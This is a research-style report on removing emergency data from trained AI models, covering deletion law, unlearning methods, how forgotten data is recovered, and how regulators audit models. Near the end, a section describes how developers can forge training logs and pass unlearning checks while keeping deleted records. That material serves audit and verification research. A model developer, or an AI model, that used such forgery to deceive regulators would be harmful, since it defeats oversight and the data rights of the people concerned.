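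Europol may soon have more data to train AI models on. In June 2026 the European Commission proposed a further regulation that would extend member states' duties to supply data and the agency's cooperation with private companies. Bellaert (2026), in *With greater power comes no extra accountability*, argues that the proposal leaves existing gaps in oversight in place. Statewatch's *New Europol proposal pushes for deregulation and more AI in policing* (2026) describes the proposal as part of a wider plan to expand the use of AI in policing.

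### Why orders against companies transfer poorly to states

A government that receives an unwelcome deletion order can ask its legislature to change the law, whereas Everalbum could not change the consumer protection law it had broken. The Europol amendment took less than six months from the date of the order.

Belgium has repeatedly passed data retention laws, which require telecoms companies to keep records of their customers' communications. Berthélémy and Lund (2026), in *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission’s mass data retention*, recount that two of these laws fell after CJEU judgments in 2014 and 2020. Parliament passed a third in 2022. It limits retention to particular areas, but Berthélémy and Lund, who belong to digital rights groups, say its criteria cover almost the whole country. Belgium's Constitutional Court upheld most of the law in 2024, and another challenge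 is now before the CJEU.

Lawmakers have a respectable argument for intervening. Unlike regulators, they are elected, and a parliament may reasonably conclude that police need certain data to solve serious crimes. But people handed over data, or had it taken from them, under the earlier rules. Singapore's 2021 tracing law caused unease for this reason, even though it was stricter than the general police powers it replaced.

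Regulators also have less authority over public bodies. The FTC regulates businesses, so it could not have ordered the NSA to delete a model. The GDPR does not cover national security, and a separate EU directive governs the police. A model that an intelligence service trained on intercepted calls would fall outside both the American remedy and the EDPB's Opinion. Where the GDPR does apply, each member state decides whether its regulator may fine public authorities, and such fines mostly move money from one public account to another.

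A model deletion order also punishes wrongdoing. Emergency collection is usually lawful because a legislature has authorized it, and an agency that trained a model while the power was in force may have done nothing wrong. When the power lapses, a regulator has no breach to remedy unless the law specified in advance what should happen to models, which the pandemic tracing laws did not do.

Regulators sometimes prevail over governments. The ban on Norway's first tracing app worked because the government accepted it instead of asking parliament for a law to authorise the app.

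If the regulator cannot take lawmakers to court, the people whose data is held may have to. After a press investigation, the migration campaign group Front-Lex asked the EDPS in July 2026 to ban any Europol processing that breaks EU law, according to Computer Weekly's *Complaint urges ban on ‘unlawful’ Europol processing of personal data* (2026). Anyone who wanted to bring a case would first have to find out that Europol held their data. That is hard when, as the head of the EDPS said in 2022, Europol itself often does not know what a dataset contains until it has analysed it.

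## Removing data from a trained model

If a regulator finds that a model contains personal data, or a law requires an agency to withdraw certain records from it, the influence of those records has to be removed from the model's weights. Researchers judge a method for doing this, called unlearning, by how closely the resulting model resembles one that never trained on the records.

### What counts as removal

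Call the full training data D, the records to remove F (the forget set) and all the others R (the retain set). The simplest test would be to train a new model on R and require the unlearned model to have the same weights. But training starts from random weights and shuffles the records, so even two runs on the same data give different weights. The formal definition therefore compares how likely each possible model is to come out of the two procedures. As Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, state it, unlearning is exact if, for every D and F,

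distribution of Unlearn(Train(D), F) = distribution of Train(R)

Few methods can meet this standard on a large model, so researchers also use a relaxed version with two tolerances, ε and δ. Let T be any set of possible models, for example all those that give a certain patient a high risk of a heart attack. Approximate unlearning requires that

Pr[unlearned model in T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model in T] + δ

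and that the same holds with the two models swapped. If 20 per cent of retrained models would fall in T, then with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.0001 between 18.1 and 22.1 per cent of unlearned models may do so. With ε = 1 the range is 7.4 to 54.4 per cent. A claim of approximate unlearning therefore means little without the two numbers. Setting both to zero gives exact unlearning again.

A model can still reveal deleted data even if its weights are nearly the same as those of a model retrained without that data. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a linear model. Suppose one weight stands for a rare disease that only one patient in the data had. A model trained without that patient would set the weight to exactly zero. If the weight is 0.001 after unlearning, the two models are almost identical, but anyone who inspects the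 weight can tell that somebody with the disease was in the data.

Developers often use "unlearning" more loosely. Yoon and colleagues list methods that train a model to refuse certain questions, overwrite particular facts, or filter its output. Filtering leaves the weights unchanged. Yoon and colleagues also point out that a model gains abilities as well as facts from training data. A model trained on someone's solved mathematics problems without permission might stop reproducing them and still be better at mathematics. Under the formal definition, it may keep that ability only if a model trained without the problems would have it too. Exact unlearning therefore both protects privacy and removes abilities gained from the data, while a filter protects only privacy, and only while it stays in place.

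### Retraining

Training a new model on only the retained records fully removes the influence of the deleted ones. Experiments in *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) confirmed that training time grows in proportion to the number of records. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) describes retraining the largest language models as computationally infeasible in most cases. Health models can be much smaller. Foresight took four days to train on eight modest processors, so computing costs would not stop NHS England from retraining it without some of its records.

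Retraining also requires the retain set. An agency that has already destroyed its data might hope to remove one person using only the model and that person's record. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) proves that this is not always possible, even for a very simple model. Suppose a hospital admits anyone whose temperature is at least the lowest recorded among past patients who needed a bed. Those patients' temperatures could have been 38.0, 38.2 and 39.1 degrees, or 38.0, 40.3 and 40.6. Either dataset produces the rule "admit from 38.0". If the patient with 38.0 asks for deletion, retraining gives a threshold of 38.2 in the first case and 40.3 in the second. Somebody who has only the rule and that patient's record cannot know which is right.

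Radić and colleagues prove a similar result for a standard type of classifier, the support vector machine. A model can avoid the problem by storing more information about its training data. But for simple threshold rules like the hospital's, being able to handle any deletion can require as much information as the whole dataset contains, so the model would be close to a second copy of the records. These are worst-case results, and methods that use only the forget set sometimes work. Still, an agency that plans to unlearn anything should do so before destroying the records it would need for retraining.

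Exact removal can also expose other people. In the hospital example, the new threshold of 38.2 is the exact temperature of a patient who did not ask to be removed. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* proves that, for some tasks, a removal method as strict as perfect retraining lets an attacker who controls a few people's records reconstruct nearly all the training data from the model's successive versions. An agency that removes people one at a time should therefore be careful about publishing each new version.

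### Training in shards

Bourtoule and colleagues devised a way to make retraining cheaper, which they call SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. It works as follows:

1. Divide the training records at random into equal parts, called shards, with each person's records in only one of them.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, without exchanging any information between the models.
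3. Within each shard, add the records in slices, and save a copy of the weights before adding the next slice.
4. To make a prediction, run all the models and take a majority vote or an average.
5. To remove a person, find their shard and slice, return to the copy saved before that slice, and retrain that one model without them.

The result is exact because none of the other models used the person's records. With 20 shards, a deletion requires retraining on one twentieth of the data. Slicing makes retraining within the shard up to 1.5 times faster for a single request. But 20 shards with 50 slices each produce 1,000 saved sets of weights, and all of them belong in the inventory.

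The savings shrink quickly as deletions accumulate. With S shards, the chance that one random deletion misses a particular shard is 1 − 1/S, and the chance that K deletions all miss it is (1 − 1/S)^K. The expected number of shards to retrain is therefore

S × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^K)

For 20 shards, this gives:

| Deletions | Shards to retrain, out of 20 | Share of the full retraining work |
|---|---|---|
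| 1 | 1.0 | 5% |
| 10 | 8.0 | 40% |
| 20 | 12.8 | 64% |
| 60 | 19.1 | 95% |
| 100 | 19.9 | 99.4% |

Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding stops saving time at about three deletions per shard, or 60 deletions in this table. In their main experiments they removed about 0.003 per cent of the data. On a dataset of 250,000 shopping records, SISA handled 8 deletions 4.6 times faster than full retraining, and on about 600,000 images of house numbers it handled 18 deletions 2.5 times faster. Both models lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a set of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories, SISA was only 1.36 times faster for 39 deletions. The model's top five guesses included the correct category about 19 percentage points less often than with ordinary training.

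Accuracy fell so much on ImageNet because each model had few examples of each category. Health records have the same problem. If 30 patients in a dataset share a rare disease, splitting the data into 20 shards gives each model only one or two of them to learn from. Starting from a model already trained on public data greatly reduces the loss of accuracy. In a smaller image test with ten shards, it kept the drop in top-five accuracy below one percentage point.

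*SoK* explains that adding shards reduces the retraining needed for each deletion but means training and maintaining more models. Suppose that the 19,000 people who should never have been in WardCast's training set are spread at random among the 1.9 million in it. With 20 shards, the university would have to retrain all 20. To halve the retraining, it would have needed about 27,000 shards, each with about 70 people, which is far too few to train a useful model.

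Sharding also has to be in place before training, so it cannot help with a model that already exists. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that the basic method's guarantee holds only if people's removal requests do not depend on the published model. After an emergency, people may well ask for removal because of something the model revealed. The paper extends the guarantee to such requests by drawing the shards independently. Sharding would suit retirement much better if an agency kept all its emergency data in a separate shard, but the agency would have to plan this in advance.

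### Certified removal from simple models

The hospital with the one-weight model could not subtract patient A's contribution from a weight it had trained in steps. Subtraction does work if the hospital instead chooses the weight with the smallest total squared error. Patient A had one illness and stayed two days, and patient B had two illnesses and stayed six, so the best weight is

(1 × 2 + 2 × 6) / (1² + 2²) = 14 / 5 = 2.8

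Guo and colleagues remove a record with a Newton step. In this example, the step divides the slope of A's squared error at the current weight by the curvature of the error on the remaining records. The slope is 2 × (2.8 − 2) × 1 = 1.6. Only B's record remains, so the curvature is 2 × 2² = 8. The new weight is 2.8 + 1.6/8 = 3.0, exactly what the hospital would get from B's record alone.

For a model that predicts yes or no, the step leaves a small error that could reveal the removed record. Guo and colleagues hide it by adding random noise when they first train the model. Each removal adds to the error, and when the total reaches a fixed limit they retrain from scratch. In one test, they trained a model to sort a million photographs by type of scene. It could lose more than 10,000 photographs before retraining, and each removal took about half a second instead of two minutes, but accuracy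 fell from 88.6 to 83.3 per cent. A network trained on other, public images processed each photograph first, so removing a photograph meant changing only the simple last layer.

The method has two weaknesses that matter for emergency data. Unusual records, which models tend to memorise, are harder to remove than typical ones. The guaranteed limit on the error also grows with the square of the number of records the holder removes at once, so removing ten times as many makes it about a hundred times larger.

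A method's deletion capacity is the number of records it can remove before accuracy suffers. In *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, Huang and Canonne (2023) worked out this limit for methods that restrict each record's influence during training. *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (2024) presents a method whose capacity grows in proportion to the dataset, and tests it by removing up to 450 of 1,000 records. Neither result makes the Newton step practical for a large network. Foresight has 243 million weights, so its full table of curvatures would have about 59 quadrillion entries. Guo and colleagues' guarantee also does not cover deep networks trained in the usual way.

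### Adjusting large models

To remove data from a large model, researchers mostly train the existing weights a little more with a changed objective. The main methods differ in what they train the model to do with the forget set. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) describes three of the five methods in the table below, and *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the other two.

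| Method | Objective for the forget set | What happens to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Make larger errors | Each step moves them in the opposite direction from ordinary training |
| Gradient difference | Make larger errors, while training normally on retained data | Two sets of steps partly cancel out, so the total change is small |
| Negative preference optimisation | Treat the records as examples of bad answers and make them less likely | Similar to gradient ascent, but the steps shrink as the records become less likely |
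| Maximum entropy | Treat every possible continuation as equally likely | They change until predictions on these records are close to uniform |
| Representation misdirection | Push the model's internal signals in a random direction | Mostly the weights around a few chosen layers change |

Approximate methods are faster than retraining. In tests on small image models, *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) reported that retraining on one dataset took about 700 seconds, while two of the approximate methods took between 8 and 60 seconds.

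Gradient ascent can overshoot, as it does in the one-weight model. After stepwise training on both patients, the weight was 1.32, and training on B alone would have given 1.20. To forget A, the hospital reverses the training rule. The formula predicts 1.32 days for A, who stayed two, so the weight falls by 0.1 × 0.68 to 1.25. The error is now larger, so the next step is larger too and takes the weight to 1.18, past the correct 1.20. A third step takes it to 1.09. To know when to stop, the hospital would need the correct weight, which it would have to find by retraining on B alone, the computation it was trying to avoid.

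*Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) argues that if the records to be forgotten are a random sample, a retrained model should do as well on them as on any other new records. A method that makes the model do badly on those records therefore moves it away from the retrained model. In one of the paper's experiments, some runs brought the model closer to the retrained one without breaking it, but unlearning 0.2 per cent of the data took about a quarter as much computation as retraining.

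*Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) measured how closely several unlearning methods matched a retrained model on TOFU, a test in which a model has to forget facts about invented authors. On a scale where zero means identical predictions, gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation scored between 0.7 and 1.2. Methods that try to restore the model's earlier behaviour scored about 0.1. One of these subtracts the weight changes that extra training on the data to be forgotten would cause.

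### Recovery after fine-tuning and rounding

By 2024 there was good evidence that these methods often hide information without removing it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten, then tested them on other facts that nobody could guess from the first. The models regained 88 per cent of their original accuracy. Testing on separate facts matters because a model retrained on the forgotten material itself may simply be learning it afresh.

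Zhang and colleagues found that unlearned models can regain forgotten knowledge without more training. Developers often round a model's weights to save memory, a process known as quantisation. Unlearned models that had also been trained to stay useful kept an average of 21 per cent of the forgotten knowledge at full precision, but 83 per cent after rounding to 4 bits per weight.

Rounding a model's weights can undo unlearning because unlearning changes them so little. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.8. At 4 bits, the allowed values are 0.1 apart. If unlearning has moved a weight from 0.312 to 0.318, both values round to 0.3 and the change disappears. At 8 bits, the allowed values are 0.00625 apart, so the two values round to 0.3125 and 0.31875, and the change remains. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) gives this as the reason 4-bit rounding can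 return a model to its state before unlearning, while 8-bit rounding often does not.

*BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization* (Yuan and Yuan, 1 December 2026) traced much of this recovery to a fault in the software that researchers had used for unlearning. Yuan and Yuan examined seven public code collections, and five stored the weights in a 16-bit format by default when running on a single processor. In that format, a weight just above 0.5 can change only in steps of about 0.004, so the program rounds away an unlearning step of 0.00001 every time. In the two most widely used tests, between 83 and 95 per cent of the weights never changed. Only weights very close to zero did, and many kinds of 4-bit rounding erase those changes.

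Yuan and Yuan corrected the fault by rounding at random, so that a step of 0.00001 moves such a weight by 0.004 about once in 390 times. They then measured how closely a model's continuations matched news articles it was supposed to have forgotten, on a scale from 0 to 100. After 4-bit rounding, the score rose by about 25 points with the fault and about 2 points without it. Very coarse rounding still brought back some text. The 2024 figure of 83 per cent therefore partly reflects how researchers stored the weights, not just the unlearning methods. Newer methods also resist recovery better. *KUDA* (2026), for example, reports no consistent recovery at either 8 or 4 bits, though the 4-bit models were somewhat less useful.

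Models can still recover forgotten data after fine-tuning, which remains a serious problem. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) sent a language model with six billion weights 100 successive requests to forget data, then fine-tuned it briefly. The first three rows below show results for gradient ascent with small, medium and large steps, followed by fine-tuning on the forgotten data. For the last row, they made 50 requests, changed only the most influential weights, and fine-tuned on retained data.

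| Unlearning | Accuracy on forgotten data, before → after fine-tuning | Accuracy on retained data, before → after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Small steps | 16.8% → 80.8% | 14.4% → 65.2% |
| Medium steps | 9.1% → 80.0% | 6.2% → 65.0% |
| Large steps | 0.0% → 2.1% | 0.0% → 1.8% |
| Selected weights only | 37.8% → 46.9% | 55.9% → 58.3% |

The original model scored 78.9 per cent on the forgotten data and 65.5 per cent on the retained data. Small and medium steps seemed to ruin the model's performance, but a little fine-tuning restored it completely. Large steps removed the data permanently, but they also removed everything else the model had learned. The result in the last row is closest to what an agency would want, but the test was weaker because the fine-tuning included no forgotten data. In their main experiments, Xu and colleagues found that a tenth of the forgotten data could be enough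 to restore performance, and a contractor with an old extract might have that much.

Lee and colleagues showed that a model's old weights can retain knowledge that no longer shows in its outputs. They trained a model with 100 million weights on English and Korean text, and a second one on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were almost the same. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only model. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to imitate the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

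Later work reached similar conclusions. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) found that a model can appear from its outputs to have forgotten data while recoverable traces remain in its internal signals. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey published in July 2026, concluded that no existing method reliably matches retraining without the forget set. Most of these experiments used language models and text that the models knew well. A model of medical codes that has memorised little about each patient has less to recover, so recovery rates may be lower. But an agency cannot assume this without testing, and tests that look only at the model's answers will miss what fine-tuning can bring back.

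### Distillation and filtering

Lee and colleagues turned their finding into a method. They first unlearn by one of the usual methods, then train a fresh model to imitate the result. The student copies the useful behaviour but not the hidden remains of the old training. Training it from random weights costs about as much as training the model in the first place, so they also tried a cheaper version in which the student starts from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

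starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

Here β sets the size of the noise. With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α = 1 only noise is left. More noise makes the forgotten ability harder to recover, but it also takes more training to repair the damage. At its strongest setting, this method produced a model that resisted recovery as well as one trained without the unwanted data, using 60 to 80 per cent of the computing needed to train that other model.

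The method also reduces labelling, because developers need to label only 0.01 per cent of the training data as unwanted. This helps a company trying to remove knowledge of weapons scattered across web pages, but it matters less to a health agency whose records carry the name of the system they came from. The student also needs data on which to imitate the teacher, and Lee and colleagues used the original training text, including the Korean. An agency would have to run the emergency records through the model once more, or find similar records that it is allowed to use.

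Developers can also filter data out before training. According to *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), filtering withstands later fine-tuning better than unlearning does, but sorting the data is difficult. One filter caught 98 per cent of the unwanted material, but only 44 per cent of what it removed was unwanted, so developers lost more than 8 per cent of their training data. An agency with good lineage records could filter by source with far fewer mistakes.

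Filtering also needs a separate training run for every version of the model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes an approach called GRAM that needs only one run. It controls which weights learn from which data, so developers can later switch off the weights for one subject. In the paper's tests, GRAM came close to the results of filtering. Like sharding, it only helps if developers set it up before training. Once a model exists, filtering its data and training again is the same as retraining on the retain set.

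### Forgetting most of the data

Retiring an emergency dataset usually means removing far more data than these methods were designed to remove. The table shows the largest removals in some of the experiments.

| Work | Method | Removed | Share of the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bourtoule and colleagues | Sharding | 39 of 1.28 million images | 0.003% |
| *Ascent Fails to Forget* | Gradient ascent with ordinary training | A small part of an image dataset | 0.2% |
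| Guo and colleagues | Certified removal | About 10,000 of 1 million images | 1% |
| *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* | Removal with a proven guarantee | 450 of 1,000 records | 45% |
| Lee and colleagues | Unlearning, then distillation | The Korean half of 2 billion tokens | 50% |

For language models, *To Each (Textual Sequence) Its Own* (2024) called forget sets of 256 and 512 passages "larger". The last row of the table also covers a different task, since Lee and colleagues wanted to remove the ability to handle Korean, whichever documents it came from. If the epidemic regulations require the university to withdraw all its records from WardCast, the share to be removed is 100 per cent.

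In that case the retain set is empty, so under the formal definition, exact unlearning would leave WardCast with only the 60 million random weights that training started from. For practical purposes, this is the same as deleting the model. An approximate method cannot do better, because any skill it preserved would come from the records it was supposed to remove. Distillation has the same problem, since everything useful that the student could learn from WardCast came from the epidemic data.

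If a substantial part of the data can stay, exact retraining gets faster as more records are removed. Training time grows with the number of records, so retraining after removing 90 per cent of them takes about a tenth of the original time. The agency then has little reason to accept the uncertainty of approximate methods. The new model will usually be less accurate, but that loss shows how much the emergency data contributed, and an unlearned model that kept its accuracy would still be benefiting from that data.

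Foresight could fall into this category. If NHS England withdrew only the GP records collected for Covid-19, it could train a new version on the other datasets in about four days or less on the same equipment. It would need to know which datasets the original model used, and the new version would lack the diagnoses that appear only in GP records.

Data is easier to remove from a model that began with public data. The Yale researchers could remove all the patients' notes exactly by deleting their fine-tuned weights and going back to the public version of Llama 3. The children's ward version of WardCast started from WardCast's weights, so it has no clean version to go back to. The hospital could keep its own young patients' records, but it would have to train a new model on them from scratch.

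## Checking that records and models are gone

An agency that says it has no other copy of a file has nothing it can produce as proof. A court or regulator can therefore only collect evidence that makes a surviving copy less likely, and anyone who has hidden a copy can usually predict where the search will stop.

### Evidence that records are gone

In 2010 a new British government scrapped the country's identity card scheme, and the Identity Documents Act 2010 required it to destroy the scheme's register. The government documented the destruction unusually well, though the register was not emergency data. The register consisted of about 500 hard drives and 100 backup tapes with the details of 15,000 cardholders, according to the Home Office press release *National identity register destroyed as government consigns ID card scheme to history* (2011). In *Minister destroys national identity register*,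 the reporter Mathieson (2011) describes watching the minister, Damian Green, feed some of the last drives into an industrial shredder in Essex. The Independent reported that the remains would go to a furnace in Birmingham. Five weeks later, in *Cancellation of the ID card scheme and destruction of the National Identity Register* (2011), Green told Parliament that he was placing the contractors' certificates of destruction in its library, with a note on the method. Decommissioning the systems and destroying the data cost about £375,000.

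The reporters could see that the machine crushed real drives, but not what the drives had held, because the Home Office had already had them wiped. Certificates are also limited, because a contractor can vouch only for the equipment it received. To find out whether a drive was missing, an auditor would have to compare the serial numbers on the certificates with the purchase and repair records of the whole system. The register was small, so the government's account is plausible, but Cambridge Analytica falsely certified that it had deleted its Facebook data.

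Besides reading certificates, an outside auditor can restore an old backup or search servers for the codes of people known to have been in the data. Australia's regulator relied on documents and interviews, and Singapore announced no audit. Searches are more likely to find copies left through carelessness than copies someone has hidden. An auditor who searches 50 of an agency's 1,000 servers at random has a 5 per cent chance of finding a copy stored on one server. If staff have left copies on 20 servers, the chance of finding at least one is almost two in three.

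If an agency stores its records only in encrypted form, destroying the key makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including old backups and copies that everybody has forgotten. The auditor then has to check only that no copy of the key survives, though a key is typically 32 bytes long, short enough to write down. Agencies can keep keys in tamper-resistant devices that use them without releasing them, or split a key between two organisations so that either can end access by destroying its half. But destroying the key doesn't affect records that somebody has already decrypted. The university had to decrypt its extract to train WardCast, so its training files and the model's weights would be unaffected.

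Access logs are useful evidence only if nobody has altered them. An agency can make undetected changes difficult by storing in each entry a hash of the previous one and sending the latest hash to an outside body every day. Changing an old entry then changes every later hash, so the log no longer matches the hashes the outside body holds. This method does not reveal copying that was never logged, such as someone photographing a screen.

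Criminal penalties, such as the five years in prison under Australia's COVIDSafe law, deter officials only if they think somebody will find out, and the person who finds out is often a colleague. A former intelligence officer exposed the US Army's files on civilians, and an anonymous researcher told UK Biobank that its data was on sale. Protecting whistleblowers therefore makes a hidden copy riskier to keep, especially if many people know about it. If each of them independently has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it in any year, a secret database that needs ten staff has a 92 per cent chance of being reported within five years. If one employee has a model on a memory stick, he would have to report himself, and the same assumption gives a 23 per cent chance of that.

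### Membership tests and false accusations

A regulator with access to a model may also want to know whether its developer trained it on records that should be gone. Membership inference tests for this, but its false positives are a serious problem when few of the suspect records were used. Suppose a regulator tests 10,000 records, of which the developer used 100. The test flags 40 per cent of the used records and 1 per cent of the others. It flags 40 records correctly and 99 wrongly, so 71 per cent of the flagged records are false positives. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that lets the tester limit the expected value of this share.

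Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, doubt that outsiders can ever know how often such a test is wrong about a large commercial model. Outsiders would need to know how the model would have treated a record if it had not trained on it, and they cannot retrain the model to find out. Testers often use newer records instead, which the model cannot have seen, but those records differ in other ways. If WardCast's training data ended in March 2024, patients from 2025 may have had a different variant of the disease and different treatment, and the model could be less sure about them for those reasons alone.

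This objection is weaker when the agency cooperates. Before deleting anything, the agency can give the regulator one list of the people in the training data and another of similar people who were left out. If the model is small, the regulator can also train new versions with and without particular records, as Knolle and colleagues did in their study of individual patients.

Even then, a membership inference test may identify the wrong person. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that these tests often flag records that merely resemble a training record. In an epidemic, two sisters in one household may have had the same medical tests on the same days. If the university removed one sister's record and kept the other's, a membership inference test could still flag the removed record. Rezaei and Liu describe how a developer could use such errors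 in court to discredit an auditor.

### Markers planted before training

Random markers avoid the problem of estimating false positives. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news publisher that adds a random nine-digit number to each article. The publisher later compares the probability a model assigns to the true number with the probabilities it assigns to all the other possible numbers. If the model never trained on the article, the true number is no more likely than any other to rank in the top 1 per cent, so the chance of a false accusation at that threshold is at most 1 per cent. This holds for any model, because the publisher knows how it drew the number. The number must be truly random and must not influence anything else in the training data.

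A regulator might use markers to check whether a model has trained on epidemic records. Before the agency sends the records to the university, an independent body adds a random A or B to the end of each person's record, as Stibbe and colleagues did, and keeps the list of letters. Later, the regulator gives a model the records without the letters and notes which letter the model gives the higher probability for each record. A model that never trained on the marked records will match the true letter half the time on average, whereas the model under test might match 53 per cent.

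For one person, this means almost nothing. A model that never saw the record has a 50 per cent chance of a match, and one that trained on it has a 53 per cent chance. If the regulator initially thought both equally likely, a match raises the probability that the developer used the record to

0.53 / (0.53 + 0.50) = 51.5 per cent

Over many people, lucky and unlucky guesses largely cancel out. The standard error, the typical distance between a result and its average due to chance alone, is √(*n* × ½ × ½) matches for *n* people, or 50 matches for 10,000 people. Guessing gives 5,000 matches on average, and the model gives 5,300, which is 300 / 50 = 6 standard errors more.

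| People tested | Matches at 53% | Average by guessing | Standard error | Standard errors above chance | Chance that guessing does as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53 | 50 | 5 | 0.6 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 530 | 500 | 15.8 | 1.9 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 5,300 | 5,000 | 50 | 6.0 | about one in a billion |

The regulator can therefore be almost certain that the developer used the dataset, but no individual in it can show that their own record was used. Stibbe and colleagues found the same pattern in their health-record audit. Adding more markers to each record would not help much, because at 53 per cent per letter, one person would need 10,000 letters to reach six standard errors, and most medical records contain far fewer events than that.

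The test also becomes much weaker if the developer used only some of the records. If it used one in ten, the overall match rate falls to 50.3 per cent, and the regulator needs a million people to get back to six standard errors.

Markers have two practical drawbacks. First, the regulator needs the marked records as prompts, so an independent body has to keep at least a sample of them, which could come from volunteers, after the agency has deleted the rest. Second, a developer who knows which codes are markers can remove them before training. In *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs*, Stibbe and colleagues describe their markers as an internal audit for the developer or data custodian, which suits an honest holder. Markers would have to look like ordinary data to catch a dishonest recipient.

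### Why the weights cannot settle the matter

Some agencies will claim that they have retrained a model without the emergency records. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows that nobody can confirm this from the weights, because training with a record and training without it can produce the same weights.

The hospital's one-weight model can reach the same weight from different records. Programs usually train on small batches, averaging the changes computed from the records in each batch. Suppose that the weight starts at 0 and each batch has two patients. Patient A, with one illness and a two-day stay, gives a change of 2 × 1 = 2. Patient B, with two illnesses and a six-day stay, gives 6 × 2 = 12. The average is 7, and the program multiplies it by 0.1, so the weight becomes 0.7. Patient C had one illness and stayed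 four days, and patient D had two illnesses and stayed five. Their changes are 4 and 10, which also average 7, so a batch of C and D would also move the weight from 0 to 0.7. If patient A asks for removal, the hospital can truthfully say that it could have obtained 0.7 without A's record.

Thudi and colleagues proved more generally that if two datasets come from the same population, the chance that batches from one can reproduce a training run on the other, within any given tolerance, approaches 1 as the batches grow. They also searched for substitute batches for a small model that reads handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000 images, each forged step produced weights within about a millionth of the originals, by their measure of distance.

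This also undermines training logs. A log records the batches and the weights at each stage, and an auditor can check it by recomputing some of the steps. But the hospital could replace A and B with C and D in its log, and the recomputed steps would still match. Thudi and colleagues concluded that a claim of unlearning makes sense only as a claim about the procedure, which an outsider must be able to inspect.

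Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, replied that forged logs are easy to detect at present. Recomputing an honest step on different hardware gives slightly different weights, but the known forgeries were often off by several orders of magnitude more, so an auditor who tolerates only the normal differences would reject them. Finding a perfect substitute batch is easy for a model with one weight, but for a model the size of Foresight the batch would have to match 243 million averages at once. Suliman and colleagues suspect that this may be computationally infeasible even for much simpler models. Their results make forged logs a smaller practical threat, but the weights are still not evidence of which records trained the model. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, showed that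 a dishonest developer can pass both planted-data tests and checks of a retraining log while preserving information from the deleted records.

The most direct way to audit a model is to repeat its training, which *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) calls the brute-force solution. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) explains why this is unworkable for large commercial models, whose developers are unlikely to hand over their data, weights and settings. A public health model is a better candidate, because a regulator can have lawful access to the records and a model like Foresight takes little compute to retrain. The regulator could remove the emergency records, choose the random starting weights and the order of the batches itself, and run the retraining inside the secure data environment. It would then know what went into the new model without having to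 infer it from the result, but it would not know whether copies of the old model still exist.

### Cryptographic proofs

A developer that cannot show its data to an auditor may be able to use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that a computation is correct that does not reveal the computation's inputs. The developer first publishes commitments, short codes that bind it to a specific dataset and set of weights without disclosing them. After a removal request, it retrains the model, commits to the new weights, and proves that they result from training on the committed dataset minus the removed records.

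In *zkUnlearner*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) give every record a hidden switch, so a developer can prove it removed records without revealing which ones or how many. They point out that a developer who chooses the training batches could produce a valid proof while picking records that imitate the deleted ones, so their system selects batches using publicly verifiable random numbers. Near-duplicates can still carry a deleted record's influence, so the developer must also prove how closely the effects of the remaining records resemble those of the deleted one, and the system flags suspicious matches.

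The main obstacle is the amount of computation the proofs require. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image model. Stibbe and colleagues trained their health model for 730,000 steps in four days. Proving that many steps at the earlier system's speed would take almost 21 years, though this is only a rough comparison because the models differ. *ZK-APEX* (2025) also calls proofs of full retraining impractical and proves an approximate unlearning step instead. Such a proof can show that the developer carried out the step, but not whether the step removed the data.

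Liang and colleagues' method proves how a model scores on test records without proving how it was trained. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the records, so it cannot adjust the model to pass, and then proves the committed model's scores. For the operations they measured, the proof takes about a minute to produce for a model with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and the auditor can check it in under half a second. A regulator could use the method to run the marker test on a model that it is not allowed to see. It would learn how the model behaves on those records, but not what the developer trained it on.

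These proofs cover only the data and weights that the developer has chosen to commit to, not any extract or checkpoint that it never declared.

### Why a fall to chance is weak proof

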